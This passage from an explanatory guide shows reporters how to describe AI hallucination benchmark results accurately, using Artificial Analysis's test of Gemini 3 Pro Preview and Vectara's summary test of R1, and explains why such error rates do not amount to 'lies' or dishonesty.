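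### Writing the sentence accurately

A reader needs to know who ran the test, when, what the model had to do, and what the percentage is out of. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a reporter could write, "In late 2025 Artificial Analysis asked the model difficult factual questions without web access. It answered 54% correctly and gave wrong answers to about 40%." To include the published rate, the reporter could add, "It gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not get fully right."

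For R1, a reporter could write, "In early 2025 Vectara's software flagged 14.3% of the model's summaries of short texts for adding or changing something." A careful reporter would mention that many of the additions were true. Both versions avoid "lies" and "dishonest" because neither test measured whether what a model asserts differs from what it takes to be true.

Headlines have less room, but "Gemini 3 Pro Gets 40% of Hard Questions Wrong" is shorter than VICE's headline about dishonesty.
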